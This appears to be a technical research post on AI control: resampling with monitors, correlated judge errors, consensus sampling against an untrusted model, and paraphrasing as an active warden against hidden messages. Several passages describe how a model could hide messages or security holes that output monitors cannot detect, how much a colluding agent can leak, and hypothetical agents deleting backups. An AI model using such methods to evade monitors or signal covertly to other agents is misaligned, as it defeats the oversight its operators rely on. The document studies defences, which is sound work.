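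Changing the model gives limited help because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company. On 38 of the 128 problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models solved 1.6 percentage points more of the problems, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Agents also share failures. A public benchmark of 500 software bugs includes 26 that none of the 175 agent systems submitted by developers fixed.

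People make correlated errors too. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write the same program, and the system uses whatever output most versions agree on. The promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

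Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These faults appeared at both universities, and Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

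Knight and Leveson tested only one small application, so the factor of ten may not carry over to others. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless, but some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and the two defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models make them cheap to produce. Versions from one model probably have more in common than programs written by 27 students, so there is more reason for caution.

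### When more judges make the check worse

Monitors make correlated errors as well. An operator might replace one language-model judge with a panel and release an output if most of the panel accepts it. Iyengar examined eight such judges on MATH-500. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the 11,015 wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of them, but a third were.

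A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already favour. If most of them accept a particular wrong answer, the panel will accept it more reliably than a single judge would. The vote also helps right answers that most judges accept, so the effect on precision depends on which gain is larger. Writing m₁ and f₁ for the error rates with one judge and mₖ and fₖ for those with k judges, Iyengar proves that the panel lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

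$$\frac{m_k}{m_1} > \frac{1-f_k}{1-f_1}$$

In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of a model's answers are right. Every judge accepts the same 90% of the right answers and rejects the rest, so voting doesn't change which right answers are accepted. Of the wrong answers, 40% are implausible, and judges accept each of these 5% of the time. The other 60% are plausible, and judges accept each of these 75% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts only the plausible ones, which make up 60%. This lowers the ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 56% to 50%. If judges instead accept each right answer 60% of the time, the large panel accepts every right answer, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel also accepts more wrong ones.

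With real judges, the effect depended on the subject. On MATH-500, moving from one judge call to nine increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%. The share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls did little harm but brought no benefit. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased that of right ones by 7%. With 64 draws per question, this added 4.8 points. An operator can't tell which case applies from the error rates of individual judges, and so has to measure m and f for the whole panel.

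### Repeated flags as evidence

The same correlation that makes resampling less useful makes its failures informative. Suppose that 10% of inputs carry persistent harm with h = 1, the rest have h = 0.1, and the monitor is perfect. Every flag then means a harmful draw. A persistent input produces k flags in a row with certainty, while an ordinary one does so with probability 0.1ᵏ. By Bayes' rule,

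$$P(\text{persistent} \mid k \text{ flags in a row}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^k}$$

| Flags in a row | Probability that the harm is persistent | Probability that the next draw is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 81% |
| 1 | 53% | 43% |
| 2 | 92% | 7% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.8% |

After one flagged output, another draw has a reasonable chance of success. After two, another draw will almost certainly fail, so the operator should stop resampling and find out what in the input or the model is causing the harm.

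Useless draws are wasteful even with a perfect monitor, and an imperfect one may also let harmful outputs through. For the monitor from the earlier examples, with m = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the probability of persistent harm is 42% after one flag and 82% after two, if its errors are independent. The second draw then has a 50% chance of completing the task harmlessly and a 9% chance of releasing harm. The third draw is more likely to release harm (17%) than to complete the task harmlessly (15%).

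The right stopping point depends on the assumed mixture. In the example, each flag multiplies the odds of persistence by ten, because a flag is ten times as likely on a persistent input as on an ordinary one. If ordinary inputs had h = 0.5, each flag would only double the odds, and two in a row would imply a 31% chance of persistence. If only one input in a thousand were persistent and the rest had h = 0.1, two flags would imply a 9% chance, and a third would raise it to about 50%. An operator can estimate the mixture by sampling flagged inputs, drawing many outputs for each without releasing them, and having people label them.

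Repeated flags can also come from a monitor that flags a legitimate task however the agent does it. Suppose that 10% of inputs are persistently harmful, 5% are harmless but always trigger a flag, and 85% are ordinary with h = 0.1. After two flags, the probabilities are 63% for persistent harm, 32% for a persistent false alarm and 5% for an ordinary input flagged twice by chance. Stopping is right in either of the first two cases, since the next draw would almost certainly trigger another flag. But the flags don't show that the agent did anything wrong. Distinguishing persistent harm from a persistent false alarm takes a person or a different kind of check. Running the same monitor again is unlikely to help because, as Iyengar notes, a judge that errs on an output once tends to err on it again.

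### Disagreement between draws as a warning sign

Draws can also provide evidence without a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. With pᵢ for the share of draws in group i, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

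Semantic entropy is zero when all ten draws mean the same thing, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.691. The method needs no labelled examples, so it can work on new kinds of question.

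Disagreement between runs is also a warning sign in agents. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks that required software tools. Agents were right 90.2% of the time when they chose similar sequences of tools across runs, and 61.2% of the time when the sequences varied. Variation in the inputs to those tools was not clearly linked to success. But 19 tasks provide only weak evidence that these inputs are safe to ignore, and the folder name may be the only dangerous part of a deletion command.

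Consistency and correctness are associated partly because agents tend to show both on easy tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs with four models and separates the tasks by difficulty. On hard tasks, an agent acted consistently in 61 combinations of task and model, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. In about 70% of those 52, the agent really had settled on a wrong answer. An operator who trusted consistent behaviour would have been misled most often on the hard tasks, where help was most needed.

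Agreement among a few draws can also hide variable harm. If h = 0.1, ten draws have a 35% chance of containing no harmful output. All ten would then agree, but the next one could still be harmful.

### When draws are near-duplicates

Even when a request has many good answers, a model may give only a few of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. It converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar these were, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

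In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these scores partly reflect a shared topic and format. When they paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of their twelve topics.

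If a monitor flagged mentions of rivers, resampling would often fail. These models mention a river 80.5% of the time on average, so five draws from one model would all mention a river at least a third of the time on average (0.805⁵ ≈ 0.34), and more often if the rate varies between models.

More randomness may not help much. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, with a rule that excludes very unlikely words, and 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied responses by changing the prompt. This could help an operator whose draws keep coming out the same, but it changes the input and therefore h, as telling the model about a flag does.

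### What agreement cannot reveal

Semantic entropy is zero when all draws agree in meaning, whether they are all correct or all contain the same error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", whether because the model was trained on false data, learned to lie for reward, or consistently fails at reasoning.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to each question, drew 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all of the answers meant the same wrong thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost by definition, since the draws behind a self-consistent error agree. The drop in other methods' scores is more informative. For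 one Llama model on science questions, a detector that uses the model's internal activations fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If harmful actions follow the same trend, more of the harm from larger models will persist across draws, and resampling will remove a smaller share of it.

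Later work suggests the problem is already serious. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, every draw fell into a single meaning group for 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers. For GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to guessing.

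Some of this failure comes from crude grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, and two financial summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries, a measure that kept the degree of similarity scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4, while the grouped version scored 0.492 on the same draws. The draws differed in details that the grouping discarded. Commands that differ only in a file path could cause the same problem for a monitor that compares an agent's draws.

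When all of a model's draws agree on a wrong answer, the probabilities it assigns to its words can sometimes expose the error, but not reliably. In 21% to 56% of such cases, the model was less uncertain about its words than it was for a typical right answer.

Exposing the remaining errors requires information from outside the model, such as a trusted document, a test of the result or a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. This is compatible with Iyengar's correlation of 0.80, because two models can fail on the same problem and give different wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues added a second model's activations to their detector, its score on self-consistent errors rose from 0.73 to 0.83 in the Llama example.

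## Drawing the replacement from other models

Persistent harm depends on the model as well as the input, so a different model given the same input may act harmlessly. Suppose a full disk leads one coding agent to delete the backups in every draw, while a second agent does so in 1% of draws. With the earlier monitor (m = 0.2, f = 0.05) and a limit of two draws, resampling from the first agent lets a deletion through 36% of the time and never completes the task. If the second agent supplies the draw after a flag, a deletion gets through 20.2% of the time and the task succeeds 75% of the time.

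Nearly all of that 20.2% comes from deletions the first agent makes and the monitor misses. If the monitor can't detect the harm at all, it never flags anything and the second agent never takes over.

### Why a random choice of model fails

An operator who doesn't know which model is at fault might pick one at random for each task. The overall harm rate is then the average of the models' rates. With two models that are harmful 1% of the time and a third that is always harmful, the average is 34%. Adding more good models lowers the average only slowly. With nine models at 1% and one at 100%, it is still 10.9%.

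A single extreme value can pull an average a long way but has little effect on a median. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start from this fact in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. For each possible output, they take the median of the probabilities that the models assign to it, then rescale the medians to add up to 1. In the three-model example, the harmful output has probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 1, so its median is 0.01 and the bad model has no effect. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this median distribution when there are too many possible outputs to list. Consensus sampling uses a similar idea in a form that software can run.

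### The procedure

The operator supplies k models, a maximum number of rounds R, and a number s, which is how many of the models the operator assumes are safe. (In the release formula, s stood for the acceptance probability, which is Z in this section.) For each input, the software runs these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest, as p₍₁₎(y) to p₍ₖ₎(y).
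3. Release y and stop with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}$$

4. Otherwise, discard y and return to step 1.
5. After R rejected outputs, abstain.

The numerator is the average of the s smallest probabilities, and the denominator is the average of all k, so the ratio never exceeds 1. It equals 1 when all the models give y the same probability. If s is at least 2 and only one model would plausibly produce y, the ratio can still be close to zero, because the numerator may include only the other models' small probabilities.

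Kalai and colleagues argue that if two models independently produced exactly the same long text, that would be a good reason to trust it even if one of them were malicious, because the other wrote it too. Exact matches are very rare, but comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to a single sampled output gives similar evidence. If one model wrote an output y and the other was about as likely to write it, releasing y adds little risk beyond that of using the other model.

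### The guarantee and its proof

Let U be any set of harmful outputs. A model's harm rate h is the total probability that it gives to the outputs in U. If S is the set of the s models with the lowest harm rates, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{harm released}) \;\le\; R \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} h_i$$

In words, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however badly the other models behave.

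The proof is short. Step 1 produces y with a probability equal to the average of all k models' probabilities. Step 3 accepts it with a probability that has the same average as its denominator. Multiplying the two cancels that average, so the probability of releasing y in any one round is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

The s smallest probabilities for y add up to no more than the probabilities from any s models, including those in S. Summing g(y) over all the outputs in U therefore gives at most the average harm rate of the models in S. This bounds the harm in one round. There are at most R rounds, so the total harm is at most R times that average.

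The exact probability has the same form as the release formula for resampling. With Z for the sum of g(y) over all outputs and g(U) for the sum over harmful ones,

$$P(\text{harm released}) = \frac{g(U)}{Z}\left(1-(1-Z)^R\right), \qquad P(\text{abstain}) = (1-Z)^R$$

As R grows, harm levels off at g(U)/Z, so the guarantee becomes pessimistic for large R. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other rule for turning the same k distributions into an output either abstains more often or has a higher worst-case risk factor.

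### A worked example

Take the three models above, with s = 2 and only two possible outputs.

| Output drawn | Probabilities from the three models | Average of two smallest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.99, 0.99, 0 | 0.495 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Harmful | 0.01, 0.01, 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 2.9% |

The comparison works like a monitor with a miss rate of 2.9% and a false alarm rate of 25%, although it doesn't examine what the output does. Each round releases a safe output with probability 0.495 and a harmful one with probability 0.01, so Z = 0.505.

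| Policy | Harm released | Completed harmlessly | Nothing released | Guaranteed limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model at random | 34% | 66% | 0% | none |
| R = 1 | 1.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| R = 2 | 1.5% | 74.0% | 24.5% | 2% |
| R = 3 | 1.7% | 86.1% | 12.1% | 3% |
| R = 10 | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% | 10% |

An operator who knew which two models were good could use one of them, get a harmful output 1% of the time, and never abstain. Consensus sampling comes close to this without that information. The bad model can't push the chance of a harmful release above 0.01 per round, because the two smallest probabilities for the harmful output never average more than 0.01. But it halves the chance of a safe release, from 0.99 to 0.495, by giving the safe output zero probability, so its main effect is to make the software abstain.

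Setting s too high removes the protection. If two of the three models are always harmful and s is still 2, each round has a 50.5% chance of releasing a harmful output and never releases a safe one. With s = 1, the chance of harm falls to 1% per round, but the software abstains in the other 99% of rounds. A single bad model is enough to force abstention when s = 1, so that setting is safe but often produces no output.

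### Harm that no monitor can recognise

The set U appears only in the proof, so the operator never has to define it, and the guarantee holds for every possible U at once. This is the main advantage over resampling with a monitor, because a monitor that only reads outputs can't detect some harms. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or text, or a security hole in a long program, in a way that inspecting the output can't reveal. Comparing probabilities may still reveal it, because the model that hid the message gives its own output a much higher probability than the other models do.

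The guarantee also limits how much an untrusted model can communicate. Kalai and colleagues show that consensus sampling produces exactly the same distribution of outputs as a different procedure, in which the s safe models supply R candidates and the untrusted models influence only which candidate gets out, if any. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, and a choice among R + 1 possibilities carries at most

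$$\log_2(R+1) \text{ bits}$$

The limit is 1 bit for R = 1, 2 bits for R = 3 and 4 bits for R = 15. By comparison, a 20-digit card number takes 67 bits. The limit covers only information beyond what the safe models would reveal. If the input contains a password and the safe models tend to repeat it, consensus sampling will repeat it too.

Each call has its own allowance, so leakage can add up across calls. At R = 3, 34 calls would be enough to leak a 67-bit number in the worst case, and an agent that takes 10,000 actions could leak 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters of plain text. The risk of harm accumulates in the same way.

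The earlier method that consensus sampling extends has the same weakness. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes training two models on separate halves of the data, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then favouring outputs that are likely under both models. The combined model is guaranteed to stay within a set number of bits of a model trained without the work. If that number is 3, copying is at most 2³ = 8 times as likely as it would be by accident. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet this standard and still let a user recover training data word for word over a series of prompts, because each prompt can reveal a few more bits.

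### Abstention and overlap

Safety needs no agreement between the models, but a useful rate of output does. The overlap of a set of models is the probability they have in common:

$$\Delta = \sum_y \min_i p_i(y)$$

The overlap Δ is 1 if the models have identical distributions and 0 if no output is possible under all of them. If two of three models are safe and overlap by Δ, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − Δ/2)^R. The two safe models in the worked example are identical, so Δ = 1 and the bound is 0.5^R, very close to the actual 0.495^R. If Δ were 0.2, the bound would be 0.9^R, and the operator would need 22 rounds to guarantee abstaining less than 10% of the time. The general version of this bound requires a majority of the models to be safe.

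Long outputs tend to have low overlap because small differences at each word accumulate. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) gives an example with two small models that predict sequences of 1,024 zeros and ones and differ only in their random seeds. Their predictions overlapped by 98.4% at a typical step, but by only 58% over whole sequences. Multiplying the step-by-step overlaps would give a much lower figure, about one in ten million. The actual overlap is higher because a step where one model assigns the higher probability often offsets a step where the other does.

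Even two copies of the same model may not fully overlap. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same small Qwen model on two serving programs. For outputs of 500 tokens (words or word fragments), the overlap on their main prompt was 41%. If two safe models overlapped that much and the third could do anything, the operator would need ten rounds to guarantee less than 10% abstention. Models from different companies would probably overlap far less, and Vyas and colleagues found little overlap in long texts even between models trained in the same way.

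The method therefore works best for short, constrained outputs. Three agents choosing between "release the software" and "don't release it" can overlap almost completely, but they will hardly overlap if each writes a page about the test results. An operator could split the page into short pieces and run the procedure on each, but every piece would be a separate call with its own leakage allowance.

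Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. Several large models could each give a short hint to the same small, trusted model, which would then write the output. The large models could also check whether the small model's answer is valid. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1, which reduces abstention but multiplies the risk bound by 2^L and adds L bits to the leakage. With L = 10, the bound grows about a thousandfold. That may be acceptable if the safe models cause the harm once in a billion outputs, but the bound is useless if they cause it once in a hundred.

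### What the guarantee assumes

Step 2 requires every model's probability for an output that another model may have written. Someone who runs the models can compute this, but many commercial services don't provide it. The proof also assumes that these figures are the probabilities each model samples from. Price and colleagues found that this assumption can fail even without bad intent. The built-in scoring functions of both serving programs gave biased figures because scoring and text generation ran different code. To get accurate figures, the team had to feed each output back through the generation process word by word.

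The other main assumption is that at least s models are safe on the given input. If every model has the same fault, consensus sampling will reproduce it. Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that such pairings lowered the correlation between errors but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, than against prompts that defeat the safety training of many models.

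### Tests on hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, both with three sources and s = 2. In the first, the sources produced strings of 64 bits. Two sources were safe: one was completely random, and the other was slightly more likely to produce ones than zeros. The third hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more than short ones, as the theory predicts. A random string contains a given one-bit secret half the time, so even the safe sources often produce the "harmful" output, and comparing probabilities does little to suppress it.

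The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. The images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 images that contained one. Picking a source at random would release such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 attempts at each setting from R = 1 to R = 4. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4.

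These abstention rates are compatible with the formula, which gives 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. But the test was about as easy as possible. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the bad source gave all its probability to a single image, which made it very easy to distinguish from the others. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful releases could be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check, and it doesn't show how the method would perform with independently trained models.

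### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published a month after consensus sampling, proposes a variant that always returns an output. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes the candidates that had the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them, and releases the one with the largest total from its k − s highest model probabilities. This changes the bound to

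$$P(\text{harm released}) \;\le\; R \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} h_i + (1-Z)^R \rho$$

where ρ is the probability that the fallback releases something harmful. The paper argues that the added term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true when the models overlap well, but then abstention is rare anyway. When overlap is low, (1 − Z)^R stays large unless R is very large, and nothing in the proof keeps ρ small.

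In the worked example with R = 1, the variant releases the only candidate whether or not it passes, which is the same as picking a model at random, so harm returns to 34%. At R = 3, the fallback runs 12.1% of the time. Two-thirds of rejected candidates are harmful, and the last step favors the harmful output because the bad model gives it a probability of 1, slightly above the 0.99 the good models give the safe one. Total harm rises from 1.7% to about 11%, while harmless completions rise only from 86% to 89%.

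The paper's own experiments look much more favourable to the variant. Averaged over the paper's settings, the "safe rate", the share of runs that end with a response from a safe model, rises from 12.6% with consensus sampling to 77.4% with the variant. Abstentions lower this rate, and consensus sampling abstained in 75.8% of runs. By subtraction, it released a response from an unsafe model in 11.6% of runs, compared with 22.6% for the variant. Among released responses, however, 48% came from unsafe models with consensus sampling, compared with 23% with the variant.

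Neither comparison measures harm directly. Consensus sampling can safely release an unsafe model's response if the safe models would have been about as likely to produce it. The unsafe models were also simulated by altering the probabilities of safe ones. An operator who can't tolerate frequent abstention might do better to pass the task to a person when all R rounds fail. Releasing a rejected candidate instead gives up the original guarantee on the inputs where the models disagree.

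## Paraphrasing and the signals it removes

Resampling, from one model or several, would discard an accurate test report just because its phrasing might carry a signal to the agent that releases the software. Paraphrasing is meant to keep the test results but change the phrasing.

### What paraphrasing keeps

The software follows three steps:

1. Hold the message before anyone receives it.
2. Give it to a second model, with an instruction to restate the content in different words.
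3. Pass on only the restatement.

The last step needs care in agent systems, because the paraphrase gives no protection if the recipient can open the original in a shared folder or find it quoted further down a thread.

Several other operations also put one text in place of another, but they preserve different things.

| Operation | Starts from | Meaning | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | The message | Kept | Replaced |
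| Translating | The message | Kept | Replaced by another language, often in the same order and layout |
| Summarising | The message | Partly dropped | Replaced |
| Editing | The message | Changed where the editor sees fit | Mostly kept |
| Resampling | The original input | Drawn again | Drawn again |

Translating a text into another language and back is one way to paraphrase it. Correcting a false claim in the text is editing rather than paraphrasing, even if the correction is right.

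The model that wrote the message is poorly suited to rewording it. It would tend to make the same choices again, and if it had placed a signal on purpose, it could put the signal back. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, argue that the model doing the rewording should be too weak to read a hidden message and carry it over. They used GPT-3.5 to reword answers from the stronger GPT-4. At 2023 prices, this added about 5% to the cost, but it added about 50% to the waiting time because rewording can't start until the answer is finished.

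### The information limit

How much of a hidden signal can survive? Information theory gives an upper limit, using a quantity called mutual information. It measures how much reading a text reduces a reader's uncertainty about a secret. With S for the secret and T for the text,

$$I(S;T) = H(S) - H(S \mid T)$$

where H(S) is the uncertainty before reading and H(S | T) the average uncertainty afterwards, both in bits. A secret with 32 equally likely values has 5 bits of uncertainty. If reading the text narrows these to 8, then 3 bits remain, and the text carried 2 bits about the secret.

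Let M be the meaning of the original message and Y the new text. The key assumption is that Y depends on the original only through M, so that once the meaning is fixed, the second model's choice of words has nothing to do with S. The information that M and Y jointly carry about S can be split in two ways:

$$I(S;M) + I(S;Y \mid M) = I(S;Y) + I(S;M \mid Y)$$

The assumption makes the second term on the left zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, because mutual information never is. That leaves

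$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;M)$$

A paraphrase can't reveal more about a secret than the meaning of the original output did. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else.

For example, suppose a purchasing agent sends a message that recommends one of four suppliers, and in three places either of two synonyms would fit, such as "quick" or "fast". The synonyms can carry 3 bits and the choice of supplier can carry 2, which is enough for 32 secrets. A paraphraser that picks its own synonyms but keeps the recommendation leaves at most 2 bits. A recipient who knows the code could read the secret with certainty from the original message, but from the paraphrase can only narrow it to 8 candidates and guess right one time in eight. Less than 2 bits may get through in practice, since an agent that has to recommend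 the cheapest supplier can't use its recommendation to signal.

This limit holds for every possible code, so the operator doesn't need to know which code the agents use or whether they use one. Like the guarantee for consensus sampling, it doesn't depend on recognising the harm.

Real paraphrasers don't fully satisfy the assumption, because they copy some of the original words. Keeping the neglected term gives a version that always holds:

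$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;M) + I(S;Y \mid M)$$

The extra term is the information that leaks through copied wording. If the paraphraser copies the original synonym half the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random, the new word matches the old one 75% of the time. Each place then leaks up to 0.19 bits, and the three together leak up to 0.57 bits. If it copies only a tenth of the time, each place leaks 0.007 bits. That is negligible for a short note, but a long report with a thousand such places could leak 7 bits.

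What the paraphraser treats as meaning also matters. Roger and Greenblatt consider a model that illustrates an abstract idea with an example. A weak paraphraser may be unable to rewrite the answer around a different example, so it keeps the original one and any signal carried by that choice. A large prime number in a cryptographic program is even harder to replace, because the paraphraser may not be able to generate another. In the inequality, M includes all such choices.

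### Wardens who rewrite

People rewrote messages to block hidden ones long before language models existed. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), a survey of methods for concealing that a message exists, describes twentieth-century postal censors who deleted the X's that lovers put in letters and moved the hands of watches in shipments. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which would have meant the same to an honest recipient, but the reply asked, "is father dead or deceased?"

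The standard model of this situation is the Prisoners' Problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1983. Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that all pass through a warden. A passive warden reads the letters and raises an alarm if one looks suspicious, while an active warden alters them to destroy any hidden message. A monitor acts as a passive warden, and a paraphraser acts as an active one.

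Anderson and Petitcolas also bound how much information the wording can hide. A compression program that has to preserve only a text's meaning needs fewer bits than one that has to reproduce the exact text, because it can store one version for all texts with the same meaning. The wording can hide at most the difference. If a report takes 600 bits to store exactly and 250 to store by meaning, its wording can hide at most 350 bits. Nobody can compress prose to its meaning reliably enough to measure this for a real message, but the total amount of choice in a text is measurable. Roger and Greenblatt found an average of 783 bits in answers from a small Llama chat model that averaged 1,274 characters, or about 630 bits per kilobyte. Paraphrasing limited the hidden-text schemes they tested to about 3 bits per kilobyte.

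According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block the hidden channel completely if the warden understands the messages as well as the prisoners do and the content separates cleanly from the spare choices. The warden does this by replacing every spare choice with a random one. If the two don't separate cleanly, the warden can only reduce the rate at which the prisoners communicate. The prisoners may also adapt. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) covers hidden computer network channels that change automatically to get past a fixed filter.

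A theoretical result in *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) favours the warden. When the prisoners have no secret key, the number of alterations needed to break their channel grows no faster than the square root of the message's length. A message 100 times as long needs at most about 10 times as many alterations, so spreading a signal over more text reduces the share of the text that must be altered to destroy it. Paraphrasing alters far more of the text than this. But the result may not apply to two copies of the same model, because they may have enough in common to serve as a key.

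Governments have also used paraphrasing to protect their own secrets. An enemy who has both an encrypted message and its exact text can compare the two and work out the settings of the cipher machine. In a draft telegram, Britain's Cabinet Office (1946) warned that releasing one message "in unparaphrased form" might let a first-class codebreaking power read everything sent that day on Typex, a British cipher machine. Muffett's *1947* reproduces a warning, issued the year after the telegram, that staff had to paraphrase such messages before showing them to anyone outside British or Allied government services. The rule exempted messages sent with a one-time pad, a cipher that stays secure even if the enemy knows the text. Paraphrasing made the comparison harder, but according to an American note from the 1940s that the NSA has published, even a paraphrase would help a codebreaker, since someone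 who knows what a message means can guess at its words.

### Minimal requisite fidelity

An active warden has to decide how much of a message to leave unchanged. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) call the right amount "minimal requisite fidelity", the level of detail that still satisfies the honest recipient but destroys hidden communication. The recipient doesn't need any detail above that level, and a sender could use it to hide information.

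Fisk and colleagues applied this to the headers of internet packets, the fixed fields at the front that hold a packet's addresses, length and handling instructions. A published specification defines what each field does, so a program can determine which changes are harmless. In describing the project, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) contrasts such "structured" carriers with "unstructured" ones, where the required fidelity depends on human perception. With an image, the warden adds noise and can only hope that viewers will accept the result. Random noise in a header could stop the packet from arriving, but the warden doesn't need it because the specification identifies the spare bits.

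Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) had already worked this way on a related problem in *Network Intrusion Detection*. An attacker can send ambiguous packets that a security monitor interprets differently from the destination computer. Their "traffic normalizer" sits in front of both and rewrites the packets so that only one interpretation remains. In the section *A Systematic Approach*, they go through the packet header field by field and ask what values are possible, how an attacker could use them, and what would break if the normalizer changed them. Clearing the padding at the end of a header breaks nothing because, under the specification, computers ignore it. Clearing the bits used to request priority handling is safe on some networks but disrupts service on others.

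They recommend normalizing everything the software can normalize correctly, even where an attack seems very unlikely, because this may stop an attack nobody has noticed. The same argument favours paraphrasing every message between two agents instead of only the flagged ones, if the paraphrases are accurate enough.

That condition is much harder to meet with prose, because no specification lists the words that a reader will ignore. If a tester writes that "the tests passed, with minor warnings", then "minor" may be filler, or it may be the tester's judgement that the software is safe to release. A paraphraser that writes "some warnings" instead may have removed the most important word in the report. In *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP*, Murdoch and Lewis note the same contrast in computer networks, where an active warden can remove most or all of the hidden data from packet headers but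 has difficulty cleaning the files inside the packets, such as photographs, without damaging them.

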